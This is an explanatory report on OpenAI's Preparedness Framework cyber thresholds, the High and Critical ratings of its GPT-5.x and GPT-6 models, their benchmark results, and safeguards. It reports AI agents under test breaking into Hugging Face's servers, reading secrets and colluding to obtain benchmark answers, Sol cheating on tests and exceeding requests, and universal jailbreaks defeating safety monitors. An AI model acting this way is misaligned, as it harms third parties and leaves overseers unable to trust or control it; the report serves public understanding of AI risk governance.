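# GPT-6 Cyber's "Critical" cybersecurity rating under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

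## The Preparedness Framework and what "High" and "Critical" mean

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, an AI model for security research. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, says the model finds exploitable flaws in software, develops fixes for them and stays within the limits that researchers set. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "Critical", the top level of the company's own scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

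The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous model capabilities and deciding which safeguards each rating requires. OpenAI applies the policy to its own models and can change it. The scale has two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the company's cybersecurity model of August 2026, reached only High, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the first model to reach Critical was GPT-6 Astra, the general model of September 2026 from which OpenAI then made GPT-6 Cyber.

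### Flaws, exploits and hardened targets

The definitions of both levels lean on a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it to gain access or control. Getting from the first to the second can take a specialist weeks, and many vulnerabilities never lead to a usable exploit at all. Security teams grade vulnerabilities by severity, from low to critical, according to how much an attacker stands to gain. (That "critical" is a grade for a single flaw and has nothing to do with OpenAI's rating for a model.)

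A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for one. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. Even a careful organisation cannot install an update to protect itself from a zero-day, as it can with a known flaw, because the maker has not yet produced one.

A hardened target is a system with strong, up-to-date defences, such as a current web browser with all its protections on. Attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over such a system, which makes a working exploit valuable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, gives the example of an iPhone exploit that needs no click from the phone's owner.

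### How OpenAI arrives at a rating

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI monitors three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research). A capability belongs on the list if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

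Each category has its own High and Critical thresholds. In general, High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger with "no ready precedent".

OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model, having set in advance the scores that would suggest it has crossed a threshold. It can also run "deep dives," in which human experts or outside laboratories test the model at length. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, along with the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined adversary could get it to do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since later techniques may draw out more. A rating therefore describes what a model can do with its refusals largely removed, which may be far more than an ordinary customer of a Critical model could ever get it to do.

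Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed. The policy calls for "holistic judgment" of everything available, including how sound the tests were, so a test score alone does not determine the decision.

If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that lists how the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each path to harm with protections, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and estimates the remaining risk. The report has to address harm from malicious users and from a misaligned model, meaning one that does damage nobody asked for. For malicious users, OpenAI may argue that the model refuses reliably, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy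 people have access. A release to vetted customers, such as that of GPT-6 Cyber, uses the last of these arguments. For misalignment, OpenAI may argue, for instance, that human and automated overseers would stop a harmful action or that the model lacks the permissions to carry one out.

The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. OpenAI's leadership, which the policy defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting them, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the policy's word. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company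 has a vote. OpenAI does commit to publishing its test results and reasoning for major releases in a document called a system card, and to bringing in outside testers when it finds that a release warrants them and they are available.

A specialised version of an existing model can ordinarily skip additional safety measures if the parent model stayed below High. GPT-6 Cyber did not qualify for this exemption because its parent model, Astra, had reached High or above.

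### The High threshold in cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Skilled attackers are scarce, and the worry at this level is that a model able to do their work would let existing kinds of attack multiply until defenders could no longer keep up.

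The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found this threshold vague and objected to its reliance on automation, since AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it replaced them. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the objection about automation is weaker because the definition introduces its two cases with "including", which leaves room for a model that removes a bottleneck by helping people. OpenAI seems to read the definition that way too. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) explained High as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial plants.

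Under that explanation, a High model may already produce zero-days against good defences, so Critical must differ from High in how many systems the model can break, how serious the results are and how little human help it needs.

### The Critical threshold in cybersecurity

A model is Critical if, when equipped with tools and left to work with no human intervention, it can search "many hardened real-world critical systems" for unknown flaws and turn what it finds into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

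Nearly every word of the first condition does some work:

- Tools: testers may give the model software with which to run and inspect programs. OpenAI is not asking what the model could do in conversation alone.
- "Functional": the exploit has to work. A proof of concept, which merely demonstrates that a flaw is real, falls short.
- "Zero-day": exploits for published flaws do not count, however difficult. A perfect score on a test built from known vulnerabilities is thus supporting evidence at most.
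- "All severity levels": this is the oddest phrase. Read literally, it asks for exploits at every grade from trivial to devastating. More probably it means that the model's ability must extend to the worst flaws and not stop at minor ones.
- "Many" and "real-world": a single break-in to a single browser is too little, and so is any number of successes on practice targets.
- No human intervention: the model covers the whole distance from search to working exploit by itself.

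OpenAI's later paraphrase is looser than its rule on the last point. *Path to Astra* (2026), the post in which OpenAI first called a model Critical, repeats the formal conditions but also describes the threshold in plainer words, as the ability to do such work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed an expert's hint every few hours would fit that description without meeting the formal conditions.

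To meet the second condition, a model must plan a new way past strong defences and then execute it. A person might name an objective, such as a particular company's customer records, and the model would have to work out how to reach it. Unlike the first condition, this one sets no minimum number of targets and does not strictly require a zero-day, since an attacker can combine known weaknesses in a way nobody has tried. OpenAI says it is concerned because novel operations are "unpredictable and scarce", which leaves defenders little to prepare against.

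A model needs to meet only one of the conditions to be Critical, so finding and building the exploits is enough, even if the model has never carried out a complete attack.

Neither condition contains a number, and OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many". It also does not list the protections that make a system "hardened", or explain where the line falls between those systems and the "reasonably hardened" targets in the High definition. "Critical" systems could be those that public life depends on, such as power grids and hospitals, or any software so widely used that much else relies on it. The policy's account of the risk mentions military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure, which favours the narrow sense, but the plain-language version in *Path to Astra* omits "critical" and has only "well-protected systems". OpenAI does give numbers for AI self-improvement,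 where one test for Critical is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. In cybersecurity, the advisory group has to supply the quantities case by case.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi judged the 2023 version's Critical thresholds uncomfortably high, given the possible consequences of a mistake. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the revised cybersecurity threshold extremely high. Less than seventeen months after publishing the revised threshold, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed it.

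### Developing and releasing a Critical model

Both the definitions and their consequences changed between the two versions of the policy.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical, each scored before and after safeguards | High and Critical, scored for capability only |
| High in cybersecurity | Proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, with no human help; or whole operations carried out from a detailed strategy | Removal of bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example through automation |
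| Critical, first condition | Zero-day exploits across all software projects | Zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems |
| Critical, second condition | New attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal | Unchanged |
| Further development | Only if the score after safeguards is high or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level standards; safeguards required during development |
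| Release | Only if the score after safeguards is medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Rivals' models | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

The first condition for Critical became easier to meet. The 2023 wording required a model to break all software, which no model could plausibly do, but a real model can meet the newer standard of "many" systems. In 2025, however, OpenAI's explanation beside the definition still justified the threshold by the danger of exploits "for all software".

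The larger change is in what a rating leads to. In 2023 OpenAI scored each model twice on the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them, and the second score determined whether the model could be developed further or released. A model rated critical without safeguards could still be developed if they lowered its score to high, and released if they lowered it to medium or below. OpenAI suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard. Even this stricter version, then, did not absolutely ban the release of a model with critical capabilities.

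In 2025 OpenAI dropped the second score, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests on the protected model, and began assessing each safeguard directly. Safeguards therefore no longer change a model's rating. GPT-6 Cyber can be rated Critical and still be on sale because the rating describes its capability, while a separate judgment about safeguards governs its release. The policy has no rule that Critical models are unsafe for release, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described the level that way.

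On paper, the framework's rule about development is severe. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none. The appendices only give examples of safeguards and a list of security practices for High models. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing any model that reached Critical at that point.

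The length of such a halt depends on OpenAI, however, because it ends when the company has written its standards, and no outsider has to approve them. After that, the general requirement is that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release the model. The rule also does not state exactly what must stop. The 2023 version was clearer on this point. It restricted the model in question and expressly allowed work that made it safer. It also included a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months, suspends its training, and resumes only with protections in place and, if qualified auditors exist, an outside audit.

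A comparable situation arose in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing any internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company's largest planned training run was on hold, while smaller ones continued. This was a partial stop, and neither post invokes the halt rule. OpenAI published the new requirements in blog posts instead of a revised policy.

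In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. In May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. On 18 August it promised that the framework "will evolve", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that another version was in preparation. Two weeks later, the company rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 wording. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for documenting the safety of training runs.

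### The clause on rivals' models

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a release increases the danger whatever OpenAI does, and strict protections on OpenAI's own model then achieve less. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

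Fortune (2025) reported that the change meant OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium risk. This is right about the direction of the change but simplifies both the old and new policies. The medium limit had applied to models after safeguards, and the new clause concerns how strong the safeguards must be, with a minimum set by the competitor's. That minimum may be low if the competitor has hardly any safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for minimising risk.

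Outsiders can readily check only two of the conditions: the public acknowledgement and, to some extent, the comparison with the rival. OpenAI itself assesses whether overall risk has increased. The Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, and the policy does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly.

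### Three imaginary models

Suppose a model can explain any published vulnerability, summarise the software maker's advisory and suggest how to install the fix. A criminal group would save some reading time, but it would still have to do the break-ins themselves, which limit how many attacks it can run. This model is below High, and the framework requires no special cybersecurity safeguards for it. Under the 2023 scale, it would have been rated low, or medium if it more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers at a key task.

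Suppose a model can take a list of company networks with reasonably maintained defences and break into each one, from first access to data theft, using only flaws that are already public. It would be rated High because it lets one operator do the work of a large team, which removes the kind of bottleneck that defines High. OpenAI would need safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, protections against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale, and strict security throughout to prevent its theft. The model would still be High if, with an expert steering, it also produced an occasional zero-day against a well-defended product.

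The last model is given current versions of thirty strongly defended products, including browsers, operating systems and the software that controls industrial plants. It works overnight without human help, and by morning it has working exploits for previously unknown flaws in twenty of them, including some of the most severe kind. This makes it Critical under the first condition, even though it has attacked no one. OpenAI's obligations begin immediately, while the model is still inside the lab, even if the company never intends to release it. Under the corresponding 2023 condition, the model would have been only High, because the wording then was "all software projects" and it found no working exploits for ten of the products.

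The definition sets no number for "many". If the model had broken three of the thirty products instead of twenty, the Safety Advisory Group would have had to decide whether three was enough, and the chief executive could have overruled its decision.

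## The "High" ratings and the August 2026 warning about Astra

At the end of 2025, no OpenAI model had a High rating in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI had judged its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max very capable but below the High threshold, and predicted that a model would cross it soon. On 10 December, the company announced that it would plan and test "as though each new model could reach 'High'".

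In support, OpenAI cited scores from capture-the-flag challenges, a kind of hacking contest. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' growing ability to work for long periods. He also thought the brute-force attacks this made possible would be fairly easy to catch in any defended network.

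### What a capture-the-flag test measures

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", behind a flaw in a program or machine. Anyone who exploits the flaw can read the flag, so grading is simple. OpenAI uses publicly available challenges that involve attacking websites, taking programs apart to find their weaknesses, and breaking badly designed encryption.

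In early 2026 OpenAI gave each model sixteen attempts at every professional-level challenge and reported how often at least one of twelve attempts would succeed. A model that scores 88% on this measure may still fail most of its individual attempts.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could get through a real company's network. Each challenge has a known flaw and a route to the flag that the designers worked out in advance, and nobody is defending the machine. The jump from 27% to 76% was still good evidence of fast progress in a skill that attackers need.

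### High as a precaution: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking

The first High rating came on 5 February 2026, for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company explained that it had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills. The attackers had to find exploits of practical value, carry an attack through from beginning to end, and do so consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and set a threshold for each:

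- Capture-the-flag challenges tested the finding of exploits. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, tested consistency. The new model succeeded in 90% of its runs, against 87% for the old one.
- The Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks, tested whole operations. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in sixteen tries, and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8.

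OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, but OpenAI called this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, since the simulated networks had less clutter than real ones and no defenders to interrupt an attack. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found some evidence against a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's long, multi-stage scenarios and was slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

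OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but that it was treating the model as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

As a precaution, OpenAI applied the safeguards that a High model needs. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used two other AI systems to monitor conversations, one to identify those about cybersecurity and the other to assess how dangerous they were. It also sent some risky requests to a weaker model. Users who often wanted the riskier functions had to prove their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI could suspend accounts.

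These protections had known weaknesses. Testers hired to attack the second monitoring system spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat the protections across many different requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because anyone who used a jailbreak would still be monitored and could be banned.

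The Preparedness Framework seemed to require safeguards whenever OpenAI used a High cyber model internally. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the coding models, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal Safeguards Report on internal use. Five months later, the most serious failure of the year happened inside OpenAI's own test systems.

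GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on 5 March, was the first general-purpose model to carry High-level cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated the reasoning of a month earlier, that the model had passed the three thresholds and so OpenAI could not rule out High. The model scored 88% on capture-the-flag and 86% on CVE-Bench, and completed 11 of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios. Its CVE-Bench score was no better than that of GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had found too inconsistent. This suggests that the company judged consistency on more than this score. GPT-5.4 Thinking made clear progress on Irregular's long scenarios, solving 5 of 11 at least once, though its average success rate was only 11%.

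OpenAI also changed the safeguards. It stopped sending risky requests to a weaker model and began blocking individual messages, but only for customers whose data it did not retain and who had not joined Trusted Access. For everyone else, it relied on monitoring and action against accounts. By May, OpenAI had extended the High safeguards to its faster "Instant" models, beginning with GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

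### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the case against Critical

Starting with GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI also had to show that its models were not Critical. It used a much harder test called VulnLMP, which gives the model research tools, a large amount of computing power, and the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model can follow many leads at once over several days, and a separate system checks whether its exploits work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had produced no working exploit of critical severity for any of the tested products "in standard configurations", and therefore ruled out Critical.

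The GPT-5.6 family followed in July, with Sol as the flagship and Terra and Luna as cheaper, smaller models. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. It released them broadly on 9 July with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which rated all three High. OpenAI had never before given that rating to the smaller members of a family, and it used firmer language than in the spring, writing that Terra and Luna "do reach" the threshold. The older capture-the-flag challenges had become too easy, so OpenAI had assembled 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, and Sol scored 96.7% on them.

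On VulnLMP, Sol kept up research campaigns for days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes. In some well-defended products it gained some control over the program, an intermediate step toward an exploit. It took one flaw further than GPT-5.5 had. But it never produced a complete exploit on its own, and OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgment about which leads to pursue further and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. OpenAI treated the result as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one.

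Outside testers came to a similar view, although their results show that Sol may have been close to the Critical threshold. Irregular had the model look for zero-days in current commercial software and hardware. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest. It found a flaw in a widely used database that let users with read-only permission change or delete data, and another in a common mobile operating system that let a malicious app read other apps' private data. Sol could evidently find serious zero-days in real products, but it fell short of Critical because it rarely succeeded and failed against the hardest targets.

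The UK AI Security Institute tested Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It never finished the attack on a second, better-defended network, but it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. The institute concluded that Sol could attack small, poorly defended business networks once it had a foothold inside, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

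For the release, OpenAI added safeguards that monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra while they write and can interrupt an answer before the user sees it. The company estimated that Sol's protections blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and reduced the success rate of the best one from 10% to zero. Human experts at the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more after OpenAI had fixed those they reported. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it kept both the rating and the safeguards.

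### GPT-5.6-Cyber

On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for vetted security professionals, with further training in cybersecurity and far fewer refusals. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) stated that the model met the threshold for High but not Critical, without the "cannot rule out" qualification OpenAI had used in February.

The specialised training had uneven effects. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding new flaws in open-source software. It did worse than Sol on a test that also graded the written report, perhaps because its reports were shorter. It also did worse on a harder exploit test with a standard step limit. OpenAI concluded that the model had improved on some tasks, but not enough for a Critical rating, and promised to publish a system card later.

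The post's examples from real software make that conclusion less obvious than it sounds. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's researchers had found:

- two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, which an attacker could combine
- at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system
- three critical ones in a popular database
- more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker greater privileges.

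The Critical threshold requires working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and most of these findings were only vulnerabilities. The threshold also rules out human help, but OpenAI says its staff used the model to investigate chosen products and does not specify how much they contributed. This is a reasonable partial defence of the rating, but outsiders could not check it without the missing system card.

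OpenAI limited access to approved people and organisations, who had to verify their identity, accept monitoring and legally attest to how they would use the model. Individual users also needed a hardware security key from 1 September.

### The Hugging Face incident

Before July, these models had shown signs that they would break rules to finish a task. In OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. The UK institute caught Sol trying to cheat in 12% of its cybersecurity test runs. During one impossible task, Sol's behaviour set off a security alert at the institute.

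Within days of the GPT-5.6 release, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and gained complete control of at least one. They also obtained login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On OpenAI's own network, they read 956 stored secrets. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on other online services.

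No person had told the agents to do any of this. They were taking a test of exploit-writing, with their refusals deliberately reduced, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published on 26 August, reports that the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, so they should not have been able to discuss anything. Some agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grading would also check how they had got it, so the break-in gained them nothing. A few agents recognised the activity as unethical and declined to join in.

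An internal research model, similar in size to Sol and never intended for release, was responsible for most of the intrusion. Sol played a smaller part, which included copying private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the cause. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company admitted responsibility two days later, calling the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". The August account called it a "warning shot" and acknowledged that OpenAI had missed earlier ones. A team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed.

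OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused part of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI then built more isolated test environments, limited their internet access and began training models to stop safely when a task turns out to be impossible.

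OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's most direct remedy was to require such monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at Sol's level or above can use tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

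On 9 July OpenAI wrote that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end. Soon afterwards, a model of similar size led an attack on Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws. This looks much like the second condition for Critical, under which a model invents and executes a new strategy against a hardened target. However, it is unclear whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened in the framework's sense, and the attack was the work of many agents that pooled what they learned. The second point is not entirely reassuring, because OpenAI observed that pooling made the agents far more capable than any one of them would have been alone, and tests that keep agents apart would miss this. OpenAI did not rate the research model in either of its statements.

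### The warning about Astra

On 7 August, while still investigating the break-in, OpenAI published a warning that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported this the same day. Some coverage is dated later, such as the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from 10 August.

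OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, based on internal tests from "the past few days" and the opinions of experts. The company gave no scores. It said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

As interim measures, OpenAI tightened its controls on internal work with Astra, requiring isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft of the model. The pause covered only activities that fell short of these requirements. Automated monitors would read Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training and testing, and could trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. For Astra, this closed the gap that had left the July tests unmonitored. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model, and to advise outside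 testers on how to work securely.

### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI has used the phrase at both thresholds. It means the company lacks good evidence either way about whether a model has a capability. The table gives OpenAI's position on each model at the time.

| Model | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex | Not reached | Not at issue |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Cannot rule out | No separate test reported |
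| GPT-5.5 | Treated as High | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Reached | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Astra, as of 7 August 2026 | Not at issue | Cannot rule out |

OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.5 and Sol were below Critical by pointing to a hard test that the models had failed. Astra's early results were strong enough that OpenAI no longer had a convincing argument of this kind. That was a good reason to take precautions, but to find that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI would have needed positive evidence that the model met one of the two conditions.

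Such a precaution can prove unnecessary, as OpenAI found with GPT-5. In August 2025 the company treated the model as High in biology without definitive evidence. In March 2026, after a randomised trial in which AI models gave novices little help with laboratory work, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 had not been High.

The difference between a model that has reached a threshold and one that only might have matters more at Critical than at High. When OpenAI could not rule out High, it applied the High safeguards, so the doubt made little difference to users. At Critical, the framework's halt rule does not cover a model that only might have reached the threshold, which was the situation when OpenAI made its partial pause.

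Much of the press reported as fact that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Axios wrote on 10 August that it had "reached critical hacking abilities", and Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined the model to be a Critical risk. OpenAI's own post the same day said only that there was "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

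## GPT-6 Astra, the first model rated "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, twenty-five days after warning that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. OpenAI also said in the announcement that Astra's safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A release required both judgments, and OpenAI released Astra to the general public on 3 September.

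OpenAI attributed the change to evidence it had gathered since early August. It did not specify which of the two conditions for a Critical rating was met. Its plain-language summary describes a model that finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them, which corresponds to the first condition. Most of the published evidence also concerns that condition.

### New tests for a stronger model

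The tests behind the High ratings were of little use for this decision. Recent models had scored so close to the maximum on capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench that a better model could hardly score higher, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired both. It also replaced VulnLMP, the long research test OpenAI had used to rule out Critical for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with newer benchmarks and trials supervised by experts. The system card gives no VulnLMP result for Astra, so outsiders cannot make the most direct comparison with earlier models, including Sol, which failed that test.

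The table gives the scores on the new automated tests. Most come from the system card, but Sol's score on ExploitBench and Astra's on ExploitGym come from Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, refreshed | The same for 20 newer flaws | 31.5% | Much lower |
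| ExploitGym | Build exploits for 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two browser engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Analyse 262 program files without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 components like those in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the engine's source code, a short description of a flaw, the fix for it and ordinary debugging tools, and tries to use the flaw to take control of the engine. A grader checks for sixteen stages of progress. If the model gets its own code to run in any of five attempts, it receives full marks for that flaw. Astra received full marks for all 41 flaws, even on its lowest reasoning setting. The engine had most of its usual protections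 but ran without the rest of Chrome, so none of these successes amounts to taking over a browser.

OpenAI warned that the perfect score might be inflated, because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned 2023 flaw. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control of the engine, which still earns full marks under the scoring rules.

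OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 severe flaws in the same engine, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5% on this set, according to figures OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September. Contamination may explain only part of the drop from 100%, because the original test counts the best of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while the newer score appears to be an average that counts only complete exploits. Astra still scored far higher than both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released that month, which scored 5.5%.

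During this second test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. The zero-days matter more to the Critical rating than either percentage, because exploits for known flaws do not count toward the threshold.

ExploitGym is the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version that keeps the model offline throughout. An attempt counts only if the model takes over a remote machine and retrieves a hidden text, and a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

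Astra's lead over Sol was fairly small on SEC-bench Pro, which tests how well models find flaws, and larger on the tests of how well they exploit them. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis in July that Sol was weak at turning crashes into exploits.

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a finished program functions without seeing its source code, as attackers on commercial software often must. The 262 files come from 19 privately written programs, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. A model solves a challenge only if it meets all six objectives. Counting the best of four tries, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra produced about a quarter as much text as Sol.

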